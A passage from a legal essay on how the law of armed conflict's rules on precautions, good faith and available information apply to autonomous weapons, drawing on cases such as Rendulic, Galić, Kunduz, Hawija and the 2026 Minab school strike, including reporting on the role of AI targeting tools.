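The same reasoning applies to proportionality, because nobody can weigh the harm and advantage of a strike until the weapon has found its target. Sari considers three solutions. A person could make the assessment at that point, which would slow the attack. The weapon could make it, although Sari thinks current AI cannot make the value judgements involved. Or the weapon could break off the attack whenever it detected a risk to civilians, which would make it much less useful.

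Sari identifies a gap in the ICRC's position, but anti-tank mines complicate Sari's argument. No person classifies the tank that drives over a mine, and the fuse hardly assesses anything, yet IHL does not prohibit these mines as such. Sari distinguishes mines from weapons that actively search for targets. That difference affects the risk, but no person examines the particular target in either case. Article 57 also requires only what is feasible. If the commander has chosen a narrow class of target in a place without civilians, there may be little left to verify later.

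The United States and the ICRC therefore disagree less in practice about short, tightly limited operations. Both could probably accept a brief search for radars in an empty valley, though the ICRC would also want the officer to be able to supervise it where feasible. The ICRC would find a month-long search across an inhabited province much harder to accept, because no officer could foresee all the possible strikes.

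### Constant care and the duty to stop an attack

Article 57 opens with a duty to take constant care to spare civilians during military operations. The word "constant" implies that the duty continues after launch. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is narrower, because it applies only once it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful.

Read alone, the words "becomes apparent" could give an officer a reason not to look. If nobody watches the munition, nothing becomes apparent, and the officer never has to stop it. The duty of constant care makes this reading hard to defend, because deliberately ignoring available information is not care. The ICRC concludes that instructions given before an attack are not sufficient on their own. Attackers must also keep collecting information during the attack, as far as feasible.

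Feasibility depends partly on the weapon. An officer cannot recall a munition that has no radio link, or intervene in a strike that takes half a second. But the ICRC considers the choice of weapon itself a precaution. If another available weapon would let a person stop the strike and so reduce civilian harm, the attacker may have to use it. The United States includes monitoring and self-destruct mechanisms among the precautions attackers should consider, but does not require that a person be able to intervene in every attack.

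According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a supervisor who is to intervene needs awareness of the situation, enough time to act and a mechanism for taking back control or switching the weapon off. An officer who has a radio link to the munition but no picture of the valley lacks that awareness, and one who sees the families just as the munition begins its final dive may not have enough time to act.

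The duty to suspend an attack is the best argument in existing law that an honest judgement is not always enough. An officer who sees the families and correctly decides that the strike must not go ahead cannot stop it if the munition cannot receive the order. Article 36 therefore treats some form of control as necessary to act on the judgement the law requires.

The argument is less convincing when no controllable weapon is available. IHL does not prohibit artillery just because gunners cannot call back a shell. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, while a loitering munition may search for hours, and much more can change in that time. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts recorded one view from the 2019 talks that a human judgement must be reasonably close in time to an attack to remain valid.

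### How quickly a judgement can age

A simple model gives some idea of what "reasonably close" might mean. Suppose the officer decides at launch that there are no civilians on the valley floor, and is right. Civilians then enter at random at an average rate of 0.2 an hour, or one every five hours. If the rate stays constant and the arrivals are independent of one another, the chance that nobody enters during *T* hours is e^(−0.2T). The chance that at least one civilian enters is therefore

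1 − e^(−0.2T).

| Time since the judgement | Chance that at least one civilian has entered |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5% |
| 1 hour | 18% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 6 hours | 70% |

With the officer's original limit of two hours, there is a one in three chance that the valley will not stay empty. The officer's honesty doesn't change that figure, but a shorter search lowers it. The officer would have to end the search after about 15 minutes to keep the chance at 5%, or after about three minutes to keep it at 1%.

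Searching a smaller area also lowers the risk. If arrivals are proportional to area, a quarter of the valley floor would receive 0.05 civilians an hour, and the munition could search it for about an hour at the same 5% risk. In this version of the model, the risk depends on area multiplied by time, so a rule that limited only one of them could fail badly. Searching an area 24 times as large as the valley floor for fifteen minutes would carry the same 70% risk as searching the valley floor for six hours.

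Real areas do not scale so neatly, because people enter across a boundary, and a square with a quarter of the area still has half the boundary. If arrivals are proportional to the boundary's length, the safe time rises to only about half an hour. The type of place also matters. Article 36 notes that a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a smaller area of land.

The model is also too simple because civilians often travel together, and shelling can empty a village in minutes. A single average doesn't show whether people arrive alone or in groups. If the same average number of people arrived in families of five, the chance of any arrival within six hours would fall from 70% to about 21%, but each arrival would put five people at risk.

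The 70% is the chance that the officer's original judgement will stop being true at some point during the six hours. The chance that a strike kills a civilian could be much lower, because people who enter the valley may pass far from any radar or leave before a strike. If each civilian arrived alone and stayed for half an hour on average, the chance of finding anyone in the valley at a particular moment would never rise above about 10%, however long the munition searched.

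The law also does not set an acceptable percentage for the risk to civilians. Proportionality depends on the expected harm and the military advantage, so an attack does not become unlawful just because a civilian enters the area. An officer might reasonably accept a 5% chance of endangering one passer-by in order to destroy an important radar, but refuse the same chance of hitting a full school bus. The rate of 0.2 is an estimate, and its value depends on the information used to make it.

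Other judgements go out of date at different speeds. A working enemy tank will probably still be a military objective tomorrow, while a requisitioned civilian lorry may stop being one as soon as the soldiers get out. The advantage of destroying either can disappear if the front moves. For this reason the ICRC wants users to choose targets whose legal status is likely to stay the same between activation and strike. Civilians may still come near such a target, so the officer also needs limits on area and time.

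Now suppose that a drone gives the officer a reliable view of the whole valley every 15 minutes, and that the officer can recall the munition. Each time the valley is empty, the officer can make the judgement again, and the chance that somebody enters before the next look is back to 5%. Somebody will still probably enter over the six hours, but the officer can suspend the search on seeing them. This requires both capabilities, because the officer might not know when to recall the munition without the drone, and could not act on learning that the judgement was out of date without the ability to recall it. If the officer lacks either, the main safeguard left is to set a small area and a short search before launch.

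## What "good faith" requires of the person deciding

The officer in the valley can keep the search small and short, but choosing those limits is a judgement. The 2019 clause requires only that people make such judgements in good faith, and it doesn't define the term. Lawyers normally use it to mean honesty, which here means that the officer really believes the strikes will be lawful and is not hiding another purpose. Reasonableness is a separate test, and a belief passes it if a competent officer with the same information and the same amount of time could have held it. An officer who sincerely believes on poor grounds that the strikes will be lawful is therefore honest but unreasonable.

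### Good faith between states

International lawyers know "good faith" mainly from the law of treaties. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states must perform their treaties in good faith and interpret them in the same way, according to the ordinary meaning of the words and the treaty's purpose. These duties govern how a state treats its treaty partners, whereas the 2019 clause concerns the people who make judgements about attacks.

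A state's good faith in performing a treaty is separate from the good faith of its officers. A government might ratify *Additional Protocol I* and then organise its command posts so that reports about civilians never reach the officers who approve strikes. Every officer could be honest, but the government would hardly be performing the treaty in good faith. An officer could also lie about a target while serving a government that takes the treaty seriously. The law of treaties therefore gives little help in deciding whether an officer's honest belief must also be reasonable.

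### Rendulic and the limits of honest judgement

The best-known ruling on honest mistakes in war comes from a US military tribunal at Nuremberg, which tried a group of German generals and gave judgment in February 1948. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reproduces the main passages.

Lothar Rendulic commanded a German army in Lapland when Finland made peace with the Soviet Union in September 1944 and told German troops to leave within fourteen days. Part of the army had to retreat about 1,000 kilometres to the Norwegian border over very poor roads. In October, Germany recalled its four best mountain divisions, which cut the army's strength by about half. Rendulic knew that the Soviets could pursue him overland and could also land troops from ships behind his lines. He knew little about their plans, because extreme cold and short days made air reconnaissance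 almost impossible. His troops removed most of the population of Finnmark, a province in northern Norway, and destroyed its houses, roads, bridges and ports. The Soviets did not follow in the strength he had expected.

The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid an army to destroy enemy property unless the necessities of war urgently require it. The judges who tried Rendulic for destroying property in Finnmark accepted that, in retrospect, the evidence could well show there had been no such necessity. They acquitted him on this charge because he had acted "within the limits of honest judgment" in the conditions of the time. Foxholes and gun emplacements in the area supported his claim that he had expected an attack.

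The judges asked for more than sincerity. They found that the conditions, as they appeared to Rendulic, were sufficient for him to reach his conclusion honestly, and they referred to a judgement made after considering "all the factors and existing possibilities". A general who burned Finnmark because he had dreamt of a Soviet landing would not have met that description, even if he was sincere.

The same judges rejected General Kuntze's plea of ignorance. He claimed that he had never heard of the rounding up of Jews and Roma in his area, although reports sent to him described it. The judges held that he could not "close his eyes to what is going on around him". If a general in charge of occupied territory received incomplete reports, he had to ask for better ones, and could not use his own failure to ask as a defence.

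The case is an imperfect guide to modern attacks. It concerned property, under a rule that made an exception for necessity, and the judges refused to let necessity excuse breaches of rules that had no such exception. They decided only whether Rendulic was guilty of a crime, and expressly left open whether the necessity had existed. Bones and Hatlehol (2024) argue in *The Inclusion of Finnmark's Devastation and Forced Evacuation Charge in Hostage* that the judges did not consider all the available information. About 500 days earlier, another Nuremberg tribunal had found Rendulic's superior, Alfred Jodl, guilty on the same facts. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, Rendulic still received a twenty-year sentence in the same trial for his other crimes.

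### The reasonable commander and the well-informed person

Later standards compare the attacker with an imagined competent person. In 2000 a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the UN court for crimes committed in the Yugoslav wars. The committee considered who should decide how much a military advantage is worth in civilian lives. It thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably disagree, and that commanders from different armies would not always agree either. It suggested using the values of the "reasonable military commander". Such commanders might differ in close cases, but in many cases they would agree that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

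This standard gives commanders a range of acceptable answers, and a commander's honest answer can fall outside it. A critic could object that the standard lets the military profession decide for itself how many civilian deaths a military advantage justifies, though it at least takes that decision away from the individual commander.

One attack that the committee reviewed shows how little we can conclude from an attacker's honest purpose. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft bombed a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. Less than a second before the first bomb struck, the person guiding it saw movement on the screen, too late to divert the bomb. The movement was a passenger train. The bridge was still standing, so the crew aimed a second bomb at the other end. The train had slid forward, smoke and cloud hid the bridge, and the second bomb hit the train as well. At least ten people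 died.

The committee did not think the crew had aimed at the train, which answers most of the criticism of the crew over the first bomb. But the crew knew a train was on the bridge before releasing the second, and it is harder to say whether a reasonable crew would have attacked again so soon. The committee recommended no investigation of this or any other incident. That doesn't mean every decision was reasonable, because the crime the committee was considering requires intention or recklessness.

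The ICTY's judges adopted a similar standard three years later, when they convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo for almost two years. *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003) holds that an attack is disproportionate if a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The judges applied the same idea to distinction, ruling that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable, in the circumstances and on the information available, to believe that the person is a combatant.

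This test requires the person deciding to be reasonably well informed and to make reasonable use of the information. An officer who doesn't read the intelligence file fails the first requirement, and one who reads it but draws an absurd conclusion fails the second.

The test still excludes hindsight. According to the ICTY's summary of the case, the judges cited a German declaration that a decision must be assessed on the information available to the person at the time. Half the victims of one shelling were soldiers, but the judges found the attack disproportionate because excessive civilian harm was clearly to be expected when it was planned. They also held that the crime of attacking civilians covers recklessness but not mere negligence, so a careless officer may break the rules on attacks without committing that crime.

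### The American Law of War Manual

The *Law of War Manual*, the US defence department's guide to the law for its own forces, relies on good faith more explicitly than these judgments do. Voss (2023) compared the manual's 2016 and 2023 editions in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*. The 2016 edition already required people who plan or authorise attacks to make the "judgments required by the law of war in good faith", based on the information available to them at the time. The GGE's 2019 clause is very close to this. The 2016 edition ruled out attacks on civilians based on speculation, but did not directly require the decision to be reasonable.

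In July 2023 the US Department of Defense reversed its position on doubt. Commanders must now presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military objective. To overcome the presumption, they need an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is military. According to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), the new wording sets no fixed standard of proof. Commanders must use professional judgement, and what is reasonable depends on circumstances such as the time and resources available, the danger to civilians if the decision is wrong, the danger to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. Speculation is not enough, so a commander who knows only that someone is a man of military age may not attack him. Commanders who hold the required belief and take feasible precautions to verify the target may attack even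 if some doubt remains.

Lawyers disagree about what this mixture requires. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former army intelligence officer, discussed it in *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a series on Articles of War, the Lieber Institute's blog. Corn points out that good faith normally describes a person's state of mind, while reasonableness depends on facts and circumstances that would justify the same decision by another commander. If the drafters meant "reasonable", they could have written it. Voss thinks the better reading is that commanders must be both honest and reasonable. That seems right, because if sincerity were enough, the list of circumstances would serve no purpose, since a change in the danger to civilians doesn't make a belief more or less sincere.

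Nasu and Watts (2023), also in Articles of War, quote two versions of a rule for doubtful objects, such as a house that the enemy may be using. An expert manual on air and missile warfare allows an attack only if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that the object has become a military objective. Colonel Ted Richard of the US Air Force proposed nearly the same rule, but with a "good faith belief" in place of reasonable grounds. A commander who has all the reasonably available information and sincerely misreads it could satisfy Richard's rule while breaking the manual's.

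### Four officers and one valley

The table applies each standard, as far as its wording allows, to four hypothetical officers considering whether to launch the radar-hunting munition. The reasonable-person column combines the ICTY report of 2000 with the Galić tests.

| Officer | Example | Honesty alone | *Rendulic* | Reasonable person | Manual, 2023 | Six states' draft articles, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
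| Honest and reasonable | The munition has passed thorough tests and the valley is empty, but a family arrives without warning | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Honest and unreasonable | The officer trusts the munition despite a test report that it often mistakes civilian weather radars for military ones | Met | Probably not met | Not met | Not met on Voss's reading | Not met |
| Dishonest and reasonable | Good intelligence points to a military radar, but the officer privately thinks it is a weather radar and wants it destroyed | Not met | Not met | Met | Not met | Not met |
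| Dishonest and unreasonable | The officer knows that the radar is civilian and invents a report to justify the launch | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |

The dishonest officer with good intelligence shows why honesty still matters. A purely objective test would excuse this officer, because another commander could have launched the munition on the same evidence. The Galić judges also examined the attacker's intent, so someone who knowingly attacks civilians cannot use plausible intelligence as a defence. A standard that requires both honesty and reasonableness gives a sensible result for all four officers, although the officer who is honest but unreasonable remains the subject of real dispute.

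### The officer who trusts a system that nobody should trust

Suppose this officer has watched the munition pick out the right radar in three demonstrations and sincerely believes that it is reliable, but the test report on the officer's desk gives an error rate of one in five. A weapon with that error rate would still get through three independent demonstrations without an error about half the time, because 0.8³ is about 0.51. The demonstrations can be enough to produce a sincere belief, but they are very weak evidence, and reasonable trust takes far more. To be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%, testers would need about 300 trials without an error, in conditions like those of the valley.

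Corn asks whether good faith clears a commander of blame for honestly reaching a judgement that no reasonable commander would have reached, or whether that commander has broken the law of war or even committed manslaughter under American military law. Corn finds no clear answer in the manual.

The tribunal that tried Rendulic would probably not have excused an officer who never opened the test report, given what it held about Kuntze. An officer who avoids the report for fear of its contents isn't being honest in any useful sense. The case is harder if the officer has read the report and sincerely dismissed it, perhaps thinking that testers are always too cautious. This officer has not concealed or avoided anything, so only a requirement of reasonable grounds can rule out the launch.

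### Whether honesty should be enough

Defenders of a good-faith standard start from the uncertainty of war. The judges in Rendulic's case mentioned the enemy's strength, equipment, fighting spirit and intentions, none of which a commander can know for certain. If the law required commanders to be right, it would condemn many careful people for bad luck. Hindsight makes this worse, because warning signs look clearer after an attack than they did before it.

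These are good arguments against judging people by results, but they do not show that honesty is a better standard than reasonableness. The Galić test is also based on the attacker's circumstances and the information available at the time, and a reasonable person with ten seconds to decide would not carry out a two-hour analysis.

A better argument is that soldiers need a rule they can use. Nasu and Watts point out that soldiers often have to decide who is a civilian in stressful, hurried and chaotic conditions, and that most have no training in legal presumptions. They worry that a demanding rule will make troops hesitate and expose them to unfair accusations. A sergeant under fire can know whether they really believe that the person in the doorway is a fighter, but not how a lawyer will later define a reasonable belief.

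That argument is much weaker for an officer who has a day to plan the use of an autonomous weapon. Even for the sergeant, good faith offers little guidance, because being told to be sincere doesn't help someone who is unsure whether to shoot. A list of things to check can help them decide.

The main objection to an honesty standard is that it rewards ignorance, because the less a commander knows, the easier it is to believe honestly that a target is lawful. In the first hours of the 2026 war with Iran, an American missile hit a school in Minab. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) puts the reported death toll at more than 150 civilians, mostly children, and calls for a war-crimes investigation. Defence officials quoted in RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course* said that the US government had intelligence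 that the former military building had become a school, but that this never reached the strike's planners. If so, the planners may have honestly believed that the target was lawful. Under a pure honesty standard, an armed force could make compliance easier by sharing less information with its planners.

Someone defending the good-faith standard can reply that good faith is only one requirement among several. Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify a target, whatever they believe about it. This reply works, but only because a separate rule requires the care that good faith does not, so honesty is not enough by itself.

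The other common objection is that nobody can disprove a claim of good faith. Voss records the worry that decision-makers will exploit a vague standard because they know no court can really apply it. But courts do infer beliefs from conduct, as the Nuremberg judges did from the foxholes in Finnmark. The Galić judges held that an apparently disproportionate attack may be evidence that civilians were the real target. The more absurd a belief is, the harder it is to accept that anyone held it, so the two standards differ less in court than they seem to on paper.

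An unreasonable belief is weaker evidence of dishonesty when it comes from trusting a machine. Few competent officers would sincerely believe that a crowded market is a barracks, but many sensible people trust software on thin evidence, so a judge could not easily conclude from an officer's misplaced trust that the officer was lying. The difference between an honest belief and a reasonable one is therefore likely to matter more for autonomous weapons than it did for generals using maps.

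### Whether due diligence amounts to reasonableness

Article 2 of the 2023 draft articles by Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States ties due diligence to the function's expected performance, the alternatives and urgency, none of which depends on the officer's sincerity. Expected performance must be based on evidence such as tests. The alternatives are those "consistent with customary military practice", which invites a comparison with what competent forces normally do and so comes close to the reasonable military commander standard. Urgency adjusts the standard to the situation. The officer who dismissed the test report would fail on performance and could not rely on urgency if nothing forced a launch that day.

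In a 2023 commentary for the Articles of War series, Bill Boothby criticises the manual for treating measures against cognitive bias as going beyond what the law requires. He argues that if an armed force knows that bias leads people to misidentify targets, and that training reduces this bias, the training is part of the legal duty to take feasible precautions.

Due diligence differs from reasonableness because it mainly concerns the care a person takes, while reasonableness also covers the conclusion they reach. An officer could read every report, question the testers, get a second opinion and still make a decision that no competent colleague would accept. The draft requires diligence in implementing the three rules on attacks, so a court might treat an absurd decision as a failure to implement them, but the wording can be read differently.

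The draft is weaker on proportionality. Article 4 forbids a commander to use the weapon when "the commander has assessed" that the civilian harm will be excessive. A commander who honestly thinks that killing twenty civilians to destroy one lorry is not excessive does not breach the literal wording. The article lists information that commanders should consider, including how many civilians are in the area and how well the weapon identifies targets, but it doesn't specify whose values they should apply when weighing it. The general duty of diligence in Article 2 may correct this. If it doesn't, the draft comes close to a standard of reasonableness for trusting a machine, but stays closer to one of honesty for weighing lives against military advantage.

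### Believing the target or believing the machine

When a person's only evidence about a target is a software label, good faith about the target depends entirely on good faith about the software. Suppose decision-support software labels a blurred shape "rocket launcher", and the officer can make out nothing in the picture. The officer may honestly believe that the shape is a launcher, but only because the officer believes that the software is usually right about such shapes. If that trust is groundless, so is the belief about the target. An officer who can see the wheels and the launch tubes has separate evidence, which would still stand if the software turned out to be poor.

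With an autonomous weapon, the honest belief that the manual requires can only be that whatever the weapon strikes will be a military objective. But if the weapon picks the wrong target in 1% of strikes and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in fifty strikes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. An officer who knows this figure cannot sincerely expect every strike to be correct. The officer can only believe that the risk is acceptable, which is a value judgement, and sincerity is very weak evidence that a value judgement is right.

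Boulanin and colleagues concluded that using an autonomous weapon would most likely be unlawful if its behaviour and effects were not sufficiently foreseeable. They urged states to work out what users must know to foresee whether a weapon will perform lawfully. The officer therefore needs grounds for believing the error rate as well as confidence in it.

Those grounds usually come from other people. Boothby considers automatic responses to threats, such as hypersonic missiles, that may leave no time for a human decision. In his provisional view, the duty of good faith then applies to the people who procure, develop, test, install, activate and monitor the system, as well as to its commanders. This fits the 2019 clause, which refers to "human beings", better than the draft articles, which refer to a "combatant". An officer who relies on a published error rate may be honest and reasonable even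 if an engineer has dishonestly and unreasonably hidden failed tests.

Spreading the duty in this way also creates a danger that everyone will act honestly without anyone considering whether the test results hold where the munition will be used. The engineer may have tested it in a desert, the procurement office may have accepted the results, and the officer may rely on both when using it in a valley with a weather station. Only the officer knows where the munition will be used, so the officer has to find out at least where the engineers tested it and what other radars were there.

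## What counts as the information available at the time

An officer who never asked where the engineers tested the munition might later argue that nobody told them. Whether that defence succeeds depends on the last part of the good-faith clause, under which people judge on "their assessment of the information available to them at the time". Versions of that phrase long predate states' discussions of autonomous weapons. Several states attached one when they joined *Additional Protocol I*, mainly to stop courts from judging commanders with hindsight.

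### "Available" and "reasonably available"

When the United Kingdom ratified the treaty in January 1998, it added statements on how it understood the text, which *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* (1998) reproduces. Under one of them, commanders and others responsible for attacks base their decisions on their assessment of "information from all sources which is reasonably available to them at the relevant time". Verdragenbank's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists similar declarations by other states.

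The differences in wording can decide a case. Suppose a report at headquarters describes families who camp near one of the valley's radars. The officer has an hour to spare and could get the report with one phone call, but doesn't call.

| State and year | Information that counts | Does the report count? |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, 1982 | "Actually available" at the time of the decision | Probably not, as the officer never had it |
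| Belgium, 1986 | Available, and "feasible for him to obtain" | Yes |
| Canada, 1990 | "Reasonably available" | Yes, if a competent officer would have called |
| Germany, 1991 | "All information available to him" | Unclear |
| Australia, 1991 | From all sources, "available to them" | Unclear, though "all sources" points towards yes |
| United Kingdom, 1998 | From all sources, "reasonably available" | Yes, if a competent officer would have called |

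All six wordings exclude hindsight, and Canada and Germany do so expressly. "Available" on its own can mean either the information the officer has or the information the officer could get. Adding "reasonably" means the officer doesn't have to search every archive, but a report the officer could have obtained with one call still counts as available.

The 2019 clause says "available" rather than "reasonably available" and leaves out "from all sources". Otherwise it is so close to the Australian and British declarations that its drafters probably drew on a familiar formula. Australia's declaration also mentions good faith, describing the military advantage anticipated from an attack as a "bona fide expectation" that the attack will contribute to its objective. The 2019 clause only describes duties found elsewhere, including the duty to verify, although an officer's lawyer could argue that the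 missing "reasonably" makes it more lenient.

### Ignorance that a phone call would cure

The declarations determine what evidence a court may use when it examines an officer's decision. How much evidence the officer had to gather first depends on Article 57, which requires doing everything feasible to verify a target. If the call to verify the target was feasible, the officer broke that duty by not making it.

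People still only have to do what is feasible. If the radar is about to guide missiles onto a friendly aircraft, the officer may not have time to call. A drone that checks this valley can't check another one at the same time. An officer also has little reason to delay an attack to learn facts that would not change the decision.

Two declarations also narrow the duty to cancel an attack when new information arrives. France accepts only a duty to take normal precautions based on the information available to the person deciding. The United Kingdom confines the duty to people with the "authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack". Under the British declaration, an officer who launches a munition with no radio link has no duty to recall it, so the earlier choice of weapon matters more.

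### One informant at Kunduz

On 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters in northern Afghanistan hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz river, a few kilometres from a German base. The German commander, whom the court papers call Colonel K., feared that the fighters would use the tankers as bombs. American aircraft sent infrared pictures in which people appeared as small shapes. An Afghan informant said by phone that everyone at the tankers was an insurgent, and repeated this when the Germans asked again. The American pilots offered to fly low over the site first to scatter the crowd. The colonel refused and ordered them to bomb the tankers.

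Many of the people on the sandbank were villagers who had come for fuel. Meloni (2021), in *Kunduz Airstrike Before European Court of Human Rights*, puts the number of civilians killed and injured at around a hundred.

The colonel could confirm from the pictures how many people were there, but he had only the informant's word for who they were. Asking the informant again could reveal a change at the river or in his story, but if he was lying or had misunderstood what he heard, he would probably give the same wrong answer each time. The low pass would have warned the villagers and given the colonel a little independent evidence from how the crowd reacted, but the fighters might have escaped.

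Germany's Federal Prosecutor General ended the criminal investigation in April 2010 after accepting that the colonel believed only insurgents were present. That belief ruled out the intent the crime required. Abdul Hanan, who had lost two sons in the strike, then argued before the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had not investigated it effectively (*Case of Hanan v. Germany*). On 16 February 2021 the court unanimously found no violation of the right to life (press release in Blätter, *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend*, 2021).

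Neither decision shows that one informant was enough, because the prosecutor had to establish what the colonel believed and the judges examined how Germany had investigated. The human rights organisation ECCHR was disappointed by the outcome, but its *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany’s responsibility* (2021) welcomed the court's finding that Germany had a duty to investigate.

### An ally's intelligence at Hawija

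The 2019 clause refers to information available to "them", meaning human beings, but an armed force spreads its information among many people. A criminal charge depends mostly on what the accused person knew. A state, however, is responsible under *Additional Protocol I* for everything its armed forces do. If it could rely on each person's ignorance separately, it could avoid blame by dividing information among them. But treating every soldier as knowing everything the force knows would make lawful attacks almost impossible. A workable test is whether a competent force, with proper procedures, would have got the information to the person deciding in time.

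That test is harder to apply when the information belongs to an ally. In June 2015, Dutch aircraft in the American-led coalition against Islamic State bombed a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside blew up and devastated nearby houses, killing at least 70 civilians, according to NL Times. An independent commission delivered its findings in January 2025, almost ten years after the strike (Dutch Ministry of Defence, *Netherlands Ministry of Defence receives Sorgdrager Committee report*, 2025).

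The commission found that the Dutch team at the command centre in Qatar had too few people and lacked intelligence experts and legal advisers, so it could not independently assess the American intelligence. NL Times reported later in 2025 that this intelligence was incomplete and inaccurate. According to PAX, the commission also concluded that the Netherlands "should and could have known" that many people, including displaced families, lived near the factory.

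The Netherlands could have found out about the residents by itself, but the amount of explosive in the factory was much harder to discover without its allies. Even so, the Dutch military knew that the factory held a large quantity and that many civilians might die. When the result depends on an unknown figure, a planner can't choose an estimate because it is convenient. As a rule of thumb, the distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the explosive's mass. If a building holds eight times as much as planners assumed, that distance doubles and the area within it quadruples.

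Responding to the report, the ministry admitted that its staffing had left significant gaps and that it should have told parliament more about the limits of its intelligence. Just Security, a law and policy journal, adds that countries outside the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of five English-speaking states, will probably keep relying on other countries' intelligence. It is more realistic to require an ally to have enough experts to ask what a claim is based on, and to refuse the mission if nobody will answer, than to require every ally to repeat all of America's intelligence work, which would end most coalition operations by smaller states.

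### The target record for the school in Minab

Machines can hold information that no person has seen. When the families stop beside the radar in the valley, the munition's camera may record them clearly. If the munition has no radio link, the officer cannot get the picture, so the picture is hard to call available. If there is a link but nobody watches the screen, the picture is available and the officer has failed to look.

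Target databases raise the same problem over years instead of minutes. An American missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. In March, The New York Times (2026), citing anonymous officials, reported the preliminary findings of a military investigation. According to those findings, officers at US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had created the strike's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which still listed the school as part of the naval base next door.

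The newspaper's study of satellite images found that the building was fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers had gone, three public entrances had opened, and a sports field had been painted on the asphalt. A Washington Post analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the separate entrances were added between mid-2015 and early 2016 and that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The military label was therefore about ten years out of date.

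An intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, but the note was in a tool that was not connected to the main target database. The newspaper also reported that the imagery was about seven years old. If that is right, the imagery was recent enough to show the new walls and the play area, and newer imagery alone might not have saved the school, because someone also had to compare it with the site's label.

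In July, Cohen reported in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. The analyst's note may never have reached the people approving targets, but according to this report the database warnings did.

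A commander who sees a warning that a building's record is old learns that the record is weak evidence of what the building is now, even though the warning doesn't reveal that the building is a school. The commander can still honestly believe the label, but has less reason to, and knows what to check.

Checking recent images of every target looks feasible, although lack of time is the commanders' best defence. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but it chose when to start and how many targets to hit, and analysts could have checked the school, a fixed building, weeks earlier. If each check took half an hour, 1,000 checks would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour day for roughly 60 analysts. The half-hour is an assumption, but the New York Times reported that the two intelligence agencies involved have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's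 regional and functional commands. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the military had clearly not taken all feasible precautions.

"The time" in the 2019 clause also covers more than one moment at Minab. An official could have corrected the database in 2019, planners could have checked the label when they built the target list, and commanders could have questioned it when they approved the strike. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, adds the interval after the first missile. It counts three missiles, while Bloomberg's sources counted two. If people watching the first explosion learned anything before launching or redirecting the next missile, that was new information they had to act on.

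### What is known about AI at Minab

The American military used AI widely in the campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that Palantir's Maven Smart System identified priority targets and helped choose weapons. Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest, although the New York Times reported that Claude did not create targets directly.

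AI's contribution to this strike is less certain. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gave a similar account. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found that the causes included over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and old imagery. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' summary of that reporting, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame.

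These accounts are compatible. People may have made the original error, and others may have failed to catch it because they thought the software would. The published reporting does not establish that Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target or changed its label. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not show an AI system deciding to attack. Just Security's suggestion that software may have made an old classification misleadingly look like the result of analysis is plausible but conjecture. By mid-October the Pentagon had not released its report, and officials planned to hold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

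Two legal assessments differ partly because they rest on different facts. Just Security, writing before CNN reported the warnings, argued that the failure to verify broke the duty to take precautions, but that a mistake caused by old data would fall well short of the intent needed for a war crime under the International Criminal Court's treaty. It allowed that the answer might differ if someone had specifically warned commanders. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because American forces had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly. Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* adds that the Americans had relied on unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, which earlier accounts had not mentioned. If so, the old label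 was not their only reason for the strike, but they still had to check what the building was.

### What a label or a confidence score is evidence of

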